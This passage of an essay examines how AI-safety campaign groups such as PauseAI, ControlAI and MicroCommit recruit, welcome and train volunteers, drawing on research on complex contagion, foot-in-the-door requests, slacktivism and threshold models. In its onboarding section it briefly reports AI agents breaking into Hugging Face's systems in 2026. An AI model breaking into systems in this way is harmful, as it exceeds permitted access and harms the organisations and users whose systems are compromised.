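People have different thresholds, so probabilities are more realistic. Suppose someone has a 5% chance of coming if one friend is going and a 30% chance if two are. Eight people with one contact each would yield 0.4 recruits on average, and four people with two contacts each would yield 1.2. In general, two volunteers will recruit more people by approaching the same person than by approaching different people if the second contact more than doubles that person's chance of coming.

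Centola tested the idea by building online networks of strangers. Some were clustered, so that people's contacts were also connected to one another, and others had random ties. When he introduced a health forum, registration spread further and faster through the clustered networks, even though information should travel faster through the random ones. The participants were anonymous and joining a forum is not much like joining a march, so the experiment supports the mechanism, but an organiser can't use it to work out anyone's threshold. A few people, presumably including Munson's self-starters, must also have a threshold of zero, or nothing would ever start.

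Complex contagion, in which people adopt a behavior only after several of their contacts have, is a reason for AI groups to recruit several people from the same office, congregation or student society instead of one from each. Petition signatures can probably spread through single contacts, which is why a video creator can collect them from followers who have never met each other.

### Invitations, flyers and advertising

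PauseAI's advice to its organisers is mostly consistent with this research. In its guide to local organising, PauseAI tells them that their best volunteers will often be friends, classmates and colleagues, and that personal contact "works best to move people to action". It also tells them to end every conversation with a specific request, such as an invitation to a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening. A friend can accept or refuse that invitation on the spot, whereas "Let me know if you'd like to get involved" would leave them to work out what to do.

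Personal invitation has the best evidence of any recruitment channel, though that evidence comes from other movements. Organisers can, however, run out of people they know to invite. A group that grows only through its founders' acquaintances will also tend to resemble the founders, and it will miss people who worry about AI but don't know anyone else who does.

Handing out flyers and running a street table both reach people who know nobody in the group. Volunteers give them a leaflet with the details of the next local event and ask them to come. PauseAI considers this effective because a volunteer can talk to dozens of people in a few hours, but the number of conversations doesn't show how many people join. If two volunteers spend three hours at a table and one person they met is still active three months later, recruiting that person took six hours of work. A group that records how each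 member found it could compare this with the time it spends on personal invitations. People who come because of a flyer also have a harder first evening than invited friends, since they arrive knowing nobody.

Recruiting through existing groups is a middle way. PauseAI suggests approaching climate organisations, trade unions, effective altruism chapters and AI safety discussion groups, whose members are already used to giving their time. Its sample message to a climate group asks the group to share PauseAI's details with its volunteer list. This is probably less effective than PauseAI's other suggestion, getting invited to speak at a meeting, because a forwarded email is much like the organisational endorsement that had no effect in Boulianne and Houle's experiment. At a meeting, several members would hear the talk together, and they could discuss it afterwards and decide to come as a group.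 Lim's finding about civic associations is consistent with this.

PauseAI also asks organisers to email university professors, who can forward a message with a sign-up link to their classes. This reaches many students for little effort, but each student receives the message alone, from someone who marks their work. It would probably work better if one or two students in the class followed up in person.

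Advertising and social media involve even less personal contact. PauseAI says that people usually hear about it through social media, a newspaper, a podcast or a search engine, and then visit its website. Every page is meant to steer visitors to a form. Those who fill it in receive an invitation to PauseAI's Discord server, and a volunteer contacts them. PauseAI also says that movements grow mostly through face-to-face interaction, so its main way of recruiting people is not the one it believes works best.

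Advertising can be worthwhile because it tells people that a group exists. A quarter of the sympathisers near Three Mile Island never learned that their local group existed. An advertisement is less likely to persuade someone who has already heard of the group and stayed away. To find out which of these two kinds of people are responding, a group could advertise in some towns but not in similar ones, then compare the number of new active members. Counting clicks or completed forms would not answer this question.

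### Books and films

Books have brought many people into the AI safety community, and most groups try to use them to recruit. In September 2025 PauseAI UK held a party for the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The following month it showed politicians in Parliament a documentary about SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety. That screening was more a lobbying event than a recruiting one, but PauseAI also recommends film nights and public screenings to its local groups.

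A book can explain the danger in far more detail than a flyer, but the reader finishes it alone, and nobody asks her to do anything. The party and the screenings partly solve that by putting interested people in a room with members. At PauseAI's public teach-ins, visitors learn about AI risk and the group's treaty proposal, then also act on it before they leave, such as by writing a letter. If Munson is right that people form convictions by acting, writing the letter may strengthen a visitor's commitment as much as hearing the talk.

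Sales are a poor measure of how well a book recruits, because someone who buys *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and goes to its launch party may well be a member already. A campaign could instead count how many people come to a reading group or meeting because of the book, and how many of them had been involved before.

### Reading groups, courses and university groups

When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the United States in 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute started an online reading group for it. From 15 September, readers covered about half a chapter a week and discussed it in the comments on LessWrong. Beginners were welcome, and people who did not want their names attached to the topic could use pseudonyms. Because the only next step was to come back the following Monday, the group suited people who wanted to examine the argument before committing to anything.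 But readers who never commented would leave no record of taking part and might never get to know anyone.

Introductory courses require a larger commitment. Lens Academy's Superintelligence 101, for instance, runs online for six weeks at about five hours a week, with discussions in small groups. Joining takes two minutes, and the academy accepts everyone. The groups introduce newcomers to a few people who are thinking about the same question, which a book cannot do. The course also offers career advice, so participants are often asked next to find a way to work on AI safety.

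BlueDot Impact's courses have a similar format and are better known. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, calls them the best it knows of for learning the main ideas in AI safety and governance. Its advice page, *Meet people*, supports this by describing the guided discussions, but gives no figures for how many students finish or what they do later. The charity also recommends conferences and local groups to newcomers, and especially university groups to students. A typical university group runs a reading group or an introductory course, then encourages its keenest members to take on a research project, apply for a fellowship or help run the group. Kairos supports many of the people who help run these groups.

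Judging BlueDot, Kairos or a university group by its results requires knowing how many people started, how many finished, and how many were doing relevant work a year or more later. Leaving out the first number can make the results look much better. If 100 people start a course, 60 finish and 15 of the graduates later work on AI safety, the organisers could truthfully say that a quarter of graduates went into the field, although only 15% of those who enrolled did.

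Even the 15% would not all be due to the course, because people who sign up for five hours of study a week are already unusually interested. If ten of the fifteen would have found such work anyway, the course made the difference for five. A selective course could estimate this by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. Lens Academy accepts everyone, so it can't do that. But if more people enrol than it can teach at once, it could choose by lottery who starts first and compare the two groups before the second one begins. Testimonials can't show the course's effect, because they come from people who finished it and liked it enough to say so.

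Courses also have different recruitment goals from campaign groups. BlueDot counts a graduate who goes into research as a success, even if that person never attends a PauseAI meeting. A campaign group that sends newcomers on a course should therefore check whether they come back.

### PauseAI UK's bet on AI progress

PauseAI UK expects advances in AI to drive much of its recruitment, and describes AI companies and AI progress as its most effective marketing tool. It reasons that other organisations already spend heavily on informing the public, and that each advance in AI will alarm more people than a leaflet could. Worried people should find the group without much help because its name states its demand and it ranks well in searches.

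The people who have joined so far fit this idea fairly well. PauseAI UK says that many of its members had never taken part in grassroots campaigning before, whereas the volunteers who went to Mississippi stood out for their experience. If most recruits came through existing activist networks, we would expect more of them to have campaigned before. A march in London is also low-risk, so a strong emotional reaction may be enough to get people to join.

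But friends may have invited even those who were new to activism. The growth in PauseAI UK's protests doesn't resolve the question, since the chapter's own efforts could also explain it.

Munson's figures suggest that only 13% of activists contact a group on their own initiative, which means that for each one who does, nearly seven others need someone or something else to bring them in. The proportion for AI groups is unknown and may well be higher, since people can now find a group online within seconds. But unless it is much higher, a group that waited for worried people to arrive would miss most of those it could have recruited.

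PauseAI UK asks local groups to give a standard talk repeatedly to new audiences. It also uses conferences to recruit for protests, having found that people sign up more readily for a speaker event than for a protest and can register for both at the same time. Even in its scenario of a million people marching after an AI catastrophe, volunteers spread the sign-up page through their own networks. PauseAI UK is therefore betting that AI progress will make recruiting easier, which is much more plausible than expecting people to join without being recruited.

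Two comparisons would test it. People in Manchester and Bristol see the same AI progress at the same time, so if one city's group grows much faster, the cause of the difference must be local. The chapter could also check whether registrations jump in the days after a major AI release or incident, and whether people who register then are as likely to become active as those who register in quieter weeks.

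The sign-up form would be the easiest place to collect evidence. PauseAI already asks new members where they are from and how they can help. It could also ask whether someone they know suggested joining and, if so, whether that person is a member.

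## What people do after a first commitment

Signing a petition takes about a minute. Organisers hope that some signers will later come to a meeting, give money or take on a task, and that having signed will make them more willing to do so. Psychologists have tested this idea in other settings since the 1960s and found that a small act can lead to a larger one, but can also replace it.

### Small requests before larger ones

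Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, psychologists at Stanford University, named the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). It means asking for a small favour first and a larger one later. In their first experiment, they telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list every household product. Among women who had answered a few questions about soap three days before, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

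Another group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them. Of the 36 women in this group, 12 later agreed to the visit, compared with 8 of the 36 who had received no earlier call, a difference that could easily be chance. Doing the small task seemed to matter more than agreeing to do it.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked residents to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" in their front gardens. About two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of them for a small favour.

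| Small request two weeks earlier | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---:|
| None | 17% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

Textbooks usually give only the 17% and 76% figures, but the petition results are more relevant to AI groups. Residents who had first been asked to sign a petition were nearly three times as likely to accept the large sign, even if the petition had nothing to do with driving. According to the textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests*, a small contribution gives people a firmer sense of support for the cause, but that can't fully explain why a petition about California's beauty worked as well as one about road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes start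 to see themselves as helpful people. If so, signing a petition about superintelligence might also make people more willing to help unrelated causes, such as a local food bank.

Each group had only about 20 to 25 people, and later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Arthur Beaman and colleagues' *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) pooled the early studies and found a real but weak effect overall, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. A later, much larger synthesis put the effect at 0.44 standard deviations when the requests were for help. If 20% of people would have agreed to the larger request anyway, that effect would raise the figure to about 35%. The true effect may be smaller, because journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures.

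A 1999 review by the psychologist Jerry Burger found that the technique works better when people actually carry out the first request, when that request involves them more, and when the second request continues the first. It can backfire when the same person makes both requests with no delay between them. Online campaigns may have this problem, because they often ask for a donation or a share on the page that appears right after someone signs. Burger's evidence came mostly from conversations and telephone calls, so a web page may work differently, but a group could easily test whether more people agree to the second request if it comes a week later.

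Organisers can also start with a large request, since people who refuse it may then agree to a smaller one. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and all of them refused. When the researchers then asked for help with a single trip to the zoo, half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo. Researchers who repeated the experiment on another continent 45 years later found similar rates. An organiser who asks someone to run a local group and is turned down can therefore still ask her to come to a meeting.

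### When token support takes the place of help

*The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza, found that people who had given token support to a cause in public were less likely to donate or volunteer afterwards than people who had given it privately. Token support means gestures that take little money or effort, such as wearing a free pin, joining a Facebook group or signing a petition. In one experiment, some people wore a poppy in public to honour Canadian war veterans, while others received one in an envelope. The people with envelopes later gave more money to veterans.

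The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good to others, so they have less reason to do anything harder. A private gesture can't satisfy that wish, so people think about their own values and act consistently with them. The difference between public and private gestures disappeared when people thought about how their values matched the charity's, or already felt closely connected to the cause.

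The main comparison was between public and private support, so it does not show that people who sign publicly become less helpful than if nobody had approached them. Visibility also can't explain all the results, because the small safe-driving sign in the 1966 experiment was meant for public display and led to the highest compliance of all. But that sign prepared residents unusually well for the larger request, because they had agreed to display it for some time and were then asked to display a bigger one. A Facebook badge does not prepare people in the same way to spend an evening stuffing envelopes.

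A related worry is that doing good makes people feel they have earned some time off. The large synthesis mentioned above found this effect reliably only when researchers measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating. Skipping a meeting about AI isn't really bad behaviour of that kind, so signing something probably doesn't make people feel entitled to stay at home.

An AI group could apply these findings by changing the order of its requests. Many campaigns first ask a new signer to share the petition with her followers, and then to do something harder. Kristofferson's results suggest inviting her to a meeting before asking her to share anything. They also suggest asking her why she signed, which would turn her attention to her own values. Sharing brings in other signers, so the group would have to weigh a few more members against many more signatures.

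### A million supporters of Save Darfur

Many people can join a campaign without becoming active in it. *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich, uses complete records of donations and recruitment for the roughly 1.2 million members of a Facebook campaign about the mass killings in Darfur, a region of Sudan. Of these members, 99.76% never donated through the campaign's page and about 72% never recruited anyone. The page raised about $91,000 over nearly three years, or 8 cents per member.

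Among members, 28% recruited at least one person, so they were more than a hundred times as likely to recruit someone as to donate. Members could do both online, but inviting someone took only a few clicks, much like joining, while donating cost money. This is encouraging for a campaign that wants to spread a petition, but it is little evidence of who would come to a meeting.

Lewis and his colleagues concluded that Facebook had created an illusion of activism. Their records can't show that joining discouraged anyone from doing more, because they had no comparable group of people who hadn't joined. Members may also have donated by post or marched without the page recording it. Even so, at the Darfur rate, a petition with 50,000 signers would produce only about 120 donors.

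### What AI campaigns ask for next

The largest AI petitions require only a name. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that the signers included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures by the time the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described it.

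Famous signers help by drawing publicity, which makes the concern respectable. An unknown signer adds one name to the total, and the statement's text includes no next step for her. Some signers found something more to do on their own. For example, thezvi argued for the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, where he also told readers that he had signed it. There is no known public count of how many other signers did anything beyond signing.

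The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of July 2026 drew its signers from a narrower group, people who work at AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The head of an AI watchdog group told the magazine that it was striking to see staff from rival companies agree. An employee may risk her standing with her managers by signing such a letter, so she may well want to know that colleagues have signed before she does.

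The letter's demand was addressed to the government, but an employee who has signed it could also do a lot at work. In *Take action*, PauseAI asks people in AI to discuss the risks with management and colleagues, get them to take a position as an institution, and hold a seminar on AI safety. Several signers at the same company could organise a seminar together as a natural second step.

Sending a prewritten message to lawmakers takes slightly more than signing a petition, usually an address as well as a name. In ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members*, an American enters her address, and the organisation generates a letter and posts it to her representatives. ControlAI then suggests its Discord server, X account and newsletter. None of these involves a particular task, and someone can follow all three for years without doing anything else. The local Citizens Chapters that ControlAI offers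 elsewhere are a more promising next step, because a member might meet someone who asks for her help.

ControlAI gives organisations a clearer path than it gives individuals. *How to Help* asks organisations to find the relevant officials, contact them and present a policy brief. Once an organisation has contacted more than five officials, ControlAI offers an advice call. For individuals, the main action is filling in a form, followed by a list of resources. A similar milestone might work for them. For instance, ControlAI could invite someone who has written to three officials to speak to a member of staff.

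The Center for AI Safety drafts and sends messages for people, and in *Reach Your Officials About AI* it promises to follow up with ways to stay involved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a page thanking people for getting involved, where it suggests contacting representatives, pledging to march and subscribing to a newsletter. Two of these steps are themselves first commitments, so a supporter could go from one organisation's form to another's and be counted in several totals without becoming an active member of any group.

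Messages that are easy to send may also carry less weight. Legislative staff say they pay most attention to messages that constituents have written themselves, and may discount form letters. On *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a website for people in Germany, a visitor with three minutes can use ControlAI's form, while someone with more time can put a public question to a member of the German or European Parliament. The answer is also public, which gives her a reason to return.

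Irreplaceable, an American group that wants to "freeze" AI, linked its petition to an event. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited visitors to sign a demand or join a walkout on 20 October 2026, and promised to tell those who joined where their nearest site was. Having a date and a place makes it harder for supporters to keep putting off the next step. If the organisers recorded who signed and who turned up, they could calculate the share of signers who took part. Their partners include nurses, climate campaigners, student groups and Humans in Control, so total turnout would include people who came for quite different reasons.

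Unlike a petition with no next step, PauseAI gives newcomers too many to choose from. It lists more than a dozen actions, from putting up flyers to lobbying a government. It first notes that few people are aware of AI risks, then tells the reader, "You are now one of them." This fits well with Freedman and Fraser's theory that people act consistently with how they see themselves. If the theory is right, the sentence may help, but suggesting one action with a date would probably help more.

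### Pledges that depend on other people

Some people would join a large march but not a small one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must be taking part before that person joins. Unlike Centola's complex contagion, Granovetter's basic model counts everyone taking part, not just a person's own contacts.

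Suppose 100 people are deciding whether to join a protest, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 sees her and joins, which makes two protesters and brings in the person with threshold 2. This goes on until all 100 are protesting.

If the second person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters, so the protest ends with one participant. The two crowds are almost identical, with an average threshold of 49.5 in the first and 49.51 in the second. A journalist would nevertheless report a mass protest in one town and a lone eccentric in the other. Turnout can therefore be low even when many people are willing to take part if others do.

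A conditional pledge can solve this problem because nobody has to go first. Suppose the organisers in the second town ask people to promise to protest if 100 people sign. Each of the 100 would be willing to protest alongside 99 others. If they all hear about the pledge and trust it, all 100 sign and then protest.

With that target, though, the protest would not happen if even one person never heard about the pledge. In practice, organisers need many more willing people than their target. If only a quarter of willing people see the pledge and sign it, a target of 100,000 signatures requires 400,000 willing people.

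In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and they aim to give at least a month's notice unless an emergency has caused a surge in pledges. The pledge has no deadline, but if it never reaches its target, they will put their effort into other strategies.

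The latest available count, from 31 May 2026, is 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. Another 1,896 sign-ups were only for news about the march. The page's designer, who posts as Raemon, had earlier appealed for more pledges in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, when there were 711. Raemon hoped to pass 1,000, the lowest number at which visitors might think the march could happen and the count might snowball. The count did pass 1,000, but any snowball effect was still very small at the end of May.

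The pledge means that nobody has to march first, but people may still wait for enough others to sign before they do. Signing when the counter shows 1,056 may seem pointless, even though it takes little effort. The open-ended date also puts some people off. One commenter objected that even with 30 days' notice, they could attend on fewer than half of all days. Others disliked the wording, which repeats the claim in the book's title. A commenter who put the chance of that claim being true below 50% was reluctant to march under it. Raemon agreed that a march of this size would probably need a broader message.

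A commenter proposed a lower target, starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, and pointed out that protests in Moscow in 2011 grew after people saw that the first one had gone well. Raemon replied that the first Moscow rally already had at least 50,000 people. Raemon thought that gathering 10,000 people for a protest about AI would take nearly as much work as gathering 100,000, and would mean asking famous people for favours that the organisers could not easily request twice. Another commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000.

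Both sides have a point, because a lower target is easier to reach but loses people who would join only a large march. Present evidence supports trying smaller targets as well. Local pledges, such as 200 people in one city, would take few resources, and their organisers would soon learn how many pledgers keep their word. Marches so far have drawn far fewer than 10,000 people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that a San Francisco protest organised by the campaign Stop the AI Race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

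If 100,000 people pledged to march, fewer might turn up. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, estimates that 59.4% of its pledgers record a donation in their first year, according to a commenter on *A big milestone*. Some of the rest may give without recording it. If people who pledged to march turned up at the same rate, about 59,400 would march. The figure would be about 70,000 if they followed through at the same rate as people who said they intended to sign the Dutch missile petition. People who hadn't pledged might make up the difference. If they didn't, anyone who came only because they expected to be one of 100,000 would have reason to distrust the next pledge.

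Stop the AI Race has applied the same idea to companies. It asks the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing the development of frontier models if every other major lab credibly does the same. A company that worries about losing to its rivals also has a threshold, and this condition lets it agree to a pause without pausing alone. Marchers can then make the demand without asking any company to put itself at a disadvantage. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but the elegance of this demand persuaded him.

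### From one act to a series

Two tools used by AI campaigners are meant to get people to act more than once. MicroCommit sends its users small tasks every week, whether or not a major campaign is under way. PauseAI's emailing tool, Activoice, works campaign by campaign, so people get another request only if PauseAI starts a new campaign and contacts them again.

MicroCommit's weekly schedule fits the foot-in-the-door research quite well, because people carry out each task, there is a delay before the next one, and the requests concern the same cause. Torchbearer Community is also building a version for organisations and a training programme for people who want to approach lawmakers directly, which could give regular users a next step.

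But repeating a task is different from taking on a larger one. Someone who spends two minutes on MicroCommit every week for a year counts as an active member throughout, and has been mobilised 52 times in the sense used earlier. She may still know nobody else in the movement and have learned no new skills. If the tasks never grow, she might even conclude that two minutes a week is all the problem requires.

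Automation makes a series of messages still harder to interpret. *Using AI to streamline your political advocacy* describes how 30 minutes of preparation with a chatbot can produce months of contact with elected representatives. Regular letters may well influence a politician who takes them as a sign of a dedicated voter. But six months of these letters would show only about half an hour of commitment from the sender, plus any time spent checking them. A group that wants to know whether its supporters are doing more should record messages sent separately from meetings attended and responsibilities taken on.

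Neither tool's totals can show whether a small act causes a larger one, because keen people do more of both. A randomised test could. Torchbearer Community could use a lottery to divide new MicroCommit users into three groups:

- **Waiting group.** They receive a thank-you message and no tasks for three months.
- **Steady group.** They receive small tasks of about the same size every week.
- **Growing group.** Their tasks gradually get harder, from sending a message to telephoning an office and then bringing a friend to an event.

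After three months, everyone would receive the same invitation to a local meeting. If the steady group attended at a higher rate than the waiting group, the small tasks would have made a larger act more likely. If the growing group attended at a still higher rate, the increase in difficulty would explain the further gain. As in a retention table, the researchers should count everyone they assigned to a group, including people who had stopped opening the emails.

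The test would need about 430 people in each of its three groups, or about 1,300 new users in all. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 5% of the waiting group came to the meeting and the true figure for another group were 10%. The number needed is not far below the total number of users MicroCommit has reported since it began. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take more than 1,000 people per group. Small campaigns may have to pool their new members to get a clear answer.

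PauseAI could run a simpler test with Activoice. It could choose 2,000 people from its mailing list who have never done anything for the group, ask a random half to email their representatives, and invite all 2,000 to a meeting two weeks later. The results below are invented.

| Group | People | Came to the meeting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asked to email, and did | 300 | 45 (15%) |
| Asked to email, but didn't | 700 | 15 (2%) |
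| Not asked to email | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |

PauseAI's request to send an email brought roughly 20 extra people to the meeting. Of those who came, 60 were from the half that received the request and 40 from the half that did not, a difference only just large enough to rule out chance. Among the people asked, those who sent the email were seven times as likely to come as those who did not. But most of the 45 senders who came were probably keen already, so Activoice can't be credited with all of them.

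## Welcoming newcomers and training organisers

Someone who comes to one meeting may never come to another. Whether she returns depends partly on her own interest, but also on how the group receives her, what it gives her to do and whether anyone teaches her to do more. Organisers have much more control over those last three than over AI progress or the news.

### From the sign-up form to a first conversation

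PauseAI publishes a six-step "member journey". In the first two steps, a person hears about the group and visits its website. In the other four, she goes from filling in the sign-up form to joining a team.

| Step | What happens | How the group might lose her |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | She fills in the form and receives an invitation to the Discord server | She doesn't use Discord, or finds a busy server where she knows nobody |
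| First contact | An onboarding volunteer writes to her and suggests a team or a vacancy | The message comes after her interest has faded |
| Volunteering | She finds a team, agrees to give her time and signs an agreement | No vacancy suits her, or the commitment looks too large |
| Contributing | She joins the team and starts work | Nobody gives her a task or shows her how to do it |

There are no published figures on how many people get through each step, so the losses in the right-hand column are likely rather than measured. PauseAI counts a newcomer as a member as soon as she fills in the form, and as an active member once she has done a task.

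PauseAI's onboarding volunteers host a welcome call every two weeks. Newcomers can go to a local social event while they wait for the next call. A volunteer may also offer them a one-to-one call to talk about what they could do.

These calls take a lot of time. If every newcomer got half an hour, PauseAI would need between 5 and 13 onboarding volunteers to welcome 50 newcomers a week, roughly its usual number, because it asks each volunteer for two to five hours a week. In summer 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. They then reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. These figures come from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, apparently a reprint of a Guardian report. Half-hour calls with all 681 people would have taken about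 340 hours and required between 68 and 170 volunteers.

PauseAI can't recruit and train that many volunteers within a week. It could instead welcome people in groups of 20, which would take about 34 calls, and then offer individual conversations to those who came. But a shy newcomer can sit through a group call without speaking and leave with nothing to do.

In a local group, the organiser usually has the first conversation with a newcomer. PauseAI advises its organisers to meet new volunteers individually, ask why they joined, explain what the group is trying to achieve, and suggest a role that fits their interests. Both people should leave knowing what the newcomer will do next. For example, a nurse who enjoys writing might agree to draft a letter to the local newspaper by Thursday, rather than to "help with media".

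Groups can also lose people for reasons unrelated to AI. PauseAI warns organisers that a surprising number of new members give up when they have a street address but can't find the right table inside the building. A sign on the table would help, and PauseAI says a printed photo costs about a dollar.

### From a first task to a first responsibility

Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after a summer of alarming news about AI. She had never taken direct action before. In autumn 2026 she met three other members in a London bar to plan how to disrupt a technology industry dinner. The *Pull the plug* report describes her as the most nervous of the four. The others included a former climate protester and someone with experience of the anti-nuclear movement. At the hotel, Emma filmed while two of the others unfurled a banner and shouted.

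Filming was useful because the group posted the video on Instagram, and it was less frightening than shouting at a room full of strangers. It also let Emma watch experienced people do the harder part. Most AI groups reject this kind of disruption, but they could introduce people to ordinary work in the same way. A newcomer might take notes at a meeting with a legislator's staff, then speak for two minutes at the next one.

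A volunteer who takes on a responsibility, rather than a task, has to make sure something happens, even if other people do much of the work. Organising a film night is a responsibility, while bringing biscuits to it is a task. PauseAI's sample roles for local groups include an events planner, a coalition builder who contacts other organisations, and a media coordinator who writes to newspapers and encourages others to do so. PauseAI also suggests that at the end of each team meeting, volunteers tell each other what they will do before the next one. The organiser can then send a short message between meetings to ask how it is going.

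PauseAI also tells its members to make "big asks" and to hand over some control, because people who feel in control are more likely to act. That may be good advice for asking someone who has already helped a few times. A big ask is riskier with a newcomer, and PauseAI's advertised onboarding role requires at least three months. The foot-in-the-door research suggests first inviting the newcomer to help host one welcome call. If she enjoys it, three months will seem less daunting. PauseAI will also learn whether she is good at it.

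### Twelve chapters compared

PauseAI has adopted Hahrie Han's distinction between mobilising and organising. For her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Han spent two years comparing local chapters of two national associations to learn why some civic groups are better than others at getting people involved and keeping them. One association campaigns on the environment, and the other gets doctors and medical students to campaign for health reform.

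Han studied six chapters in each association and paired chapters that worked on similar issues in similar communities and recruited similar people, but differed in engagement, according to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a summary by an organiser at the effective altruism group EA Netherlands. Because of this pairing, a wealthier town or a more popular issue is less likely to explain the difference in engagement.

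The contrast was starkest in the environmental association. All three high-engagement chapters held social events with a political purpose, such as dinners and bike rides, and none of the three low-engagement chapters did. Two of the high-engagement chapters held regular evenings when activists met to phone other activists. At one that Han attended, people spent the first 15 to 30 minutes chatting over food and drinks. One man who had finished his calls stayed to keep his friends company.

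Low-engagement chapters relied more on work people could do alone, such as writing for the newsletter or posting on social media. One chapter asked volunteers to research policy, but a single person with relevant expertise usually did the work. AI groups could easily do the same, since they attract people who like reading and writing about AI. A volunteer can write an excellent briefing on superintelligence at home without meeting anyone who might ask her to take on other work.

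High-engagement chapters also let volunteers make decisions. They asked activists to design events, handle logistics and recruit people to attend. In one low-engagement chapter, a staff member gave activists detailed instructions to make their work easy. Two high-engagement chapters put people in campaign teams with a definite goal, which gave them a better sense of why their work mattered.

Easy tasks are still useful. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* points out that high-engagement chapters both organised and mobilised people. A chapter might mobilise a hundred people to email a politician, then invite the ten who added a personal story to help plan the next campaign. The organiser at EA Netherlands thinks effective altruism groups have done too much organising and should try harder to reach more people. The same could be true of an AI group with twelve devoted members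 and no newcomers.

Han's comparison can't prove that dinners and decision-making caused high engagement. The low-engagement chapters held fewer events partly because they couldn't get enough people to make a social evening worthwhile, so low engagement may have prevented the dinners. Han also recorded what leaders mentioned when she asked about their work, which isn't a complete list of what they did. Even if three of the six environmental chapters held social events for reasons unrelated to engagement, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they were the three high-engagement chapters. Han compared many practices, so one such match would not be very surprising.

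A larger study of a much older organisation gives her conclusions some support. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation founded in 1892, has hundreds of local groups. Kenneth Andrews, Marshall Ganz, Han and two colleagues surveyed these groups and their leaders for a study published in 2010. Money and favourable surroundings helped, but groups also did better at engaging members and developing leaders if they had committed activists and a strong programme of activities. The direction of cause is again uncertain, because a thriving group attracts committed people.

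### Three experiments with more personal requests

Experiments can show which way causation runs. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports three experiments in which civic organisations made some of their requests more personal. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* gives the main results.

| Request | What made it more personal | Result |
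|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition, by email | The email mentioned a goal that the person had given in an earlier survey | Almost three times as likely to sign as with the standard email |
| Recruit three other people, by email | The email mentioned that the person was a new member | Three times as likely to recruit others |
| Come to another event, by telephone | The caller asked how the last event had gone and what the person had got out of it | 42% came, compared with 12.5% after an ordinary call |

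The telephone experiment is the most useful for a group that wants newcomers to come back. If 100 people came to a first meeting and the same rates applied, 12 or 13 would return after ordinary calls and 42 would return after calls that asked about their experience. If the better calls took 15 minutes each, the total would be 25 hours, or less than an hour for each extra person who returned.

But the people in that experiment had already attended an event, so they were keener than people who had only signed a form. The more effective call also involved more conversation, so it may have worked because the caller spent longer with people, not because they reflected on what they had done. The difference matters mainly to organisers who plan to replace the call with a survey.

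The Commons Library summary gives no sample sizes, which makes the results hard to weigh. Rates of 12.5% and 42% could mean 3 and 10 people in groups of 24, a barely statistically significant difference, or 30 and 100 people in groups of 240, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Without a baseline rate, "three times as likely" could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

One concern in the summary is that organisers might use these methods as tricks to get more signatures without forming any relationship. Two of the experiments changed only the wording of an email. Their results show that people respond to signs of personal interest, but not that the organisation knew them any better afterwards. If the next email is as impersonal as before, the effect could wear off.

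Personal appeals can also fail. Before the American midterm elections of 2022, one programme asked people to mobilise their friends to vote. A trial covering nearly 68,000 of those friends found no increase in turnout, and the programme's designers hoped to get the mobilisers to follow through more often. Volunteers may not approach their friends when asked, so a group needs to check whether they make the planned calls.

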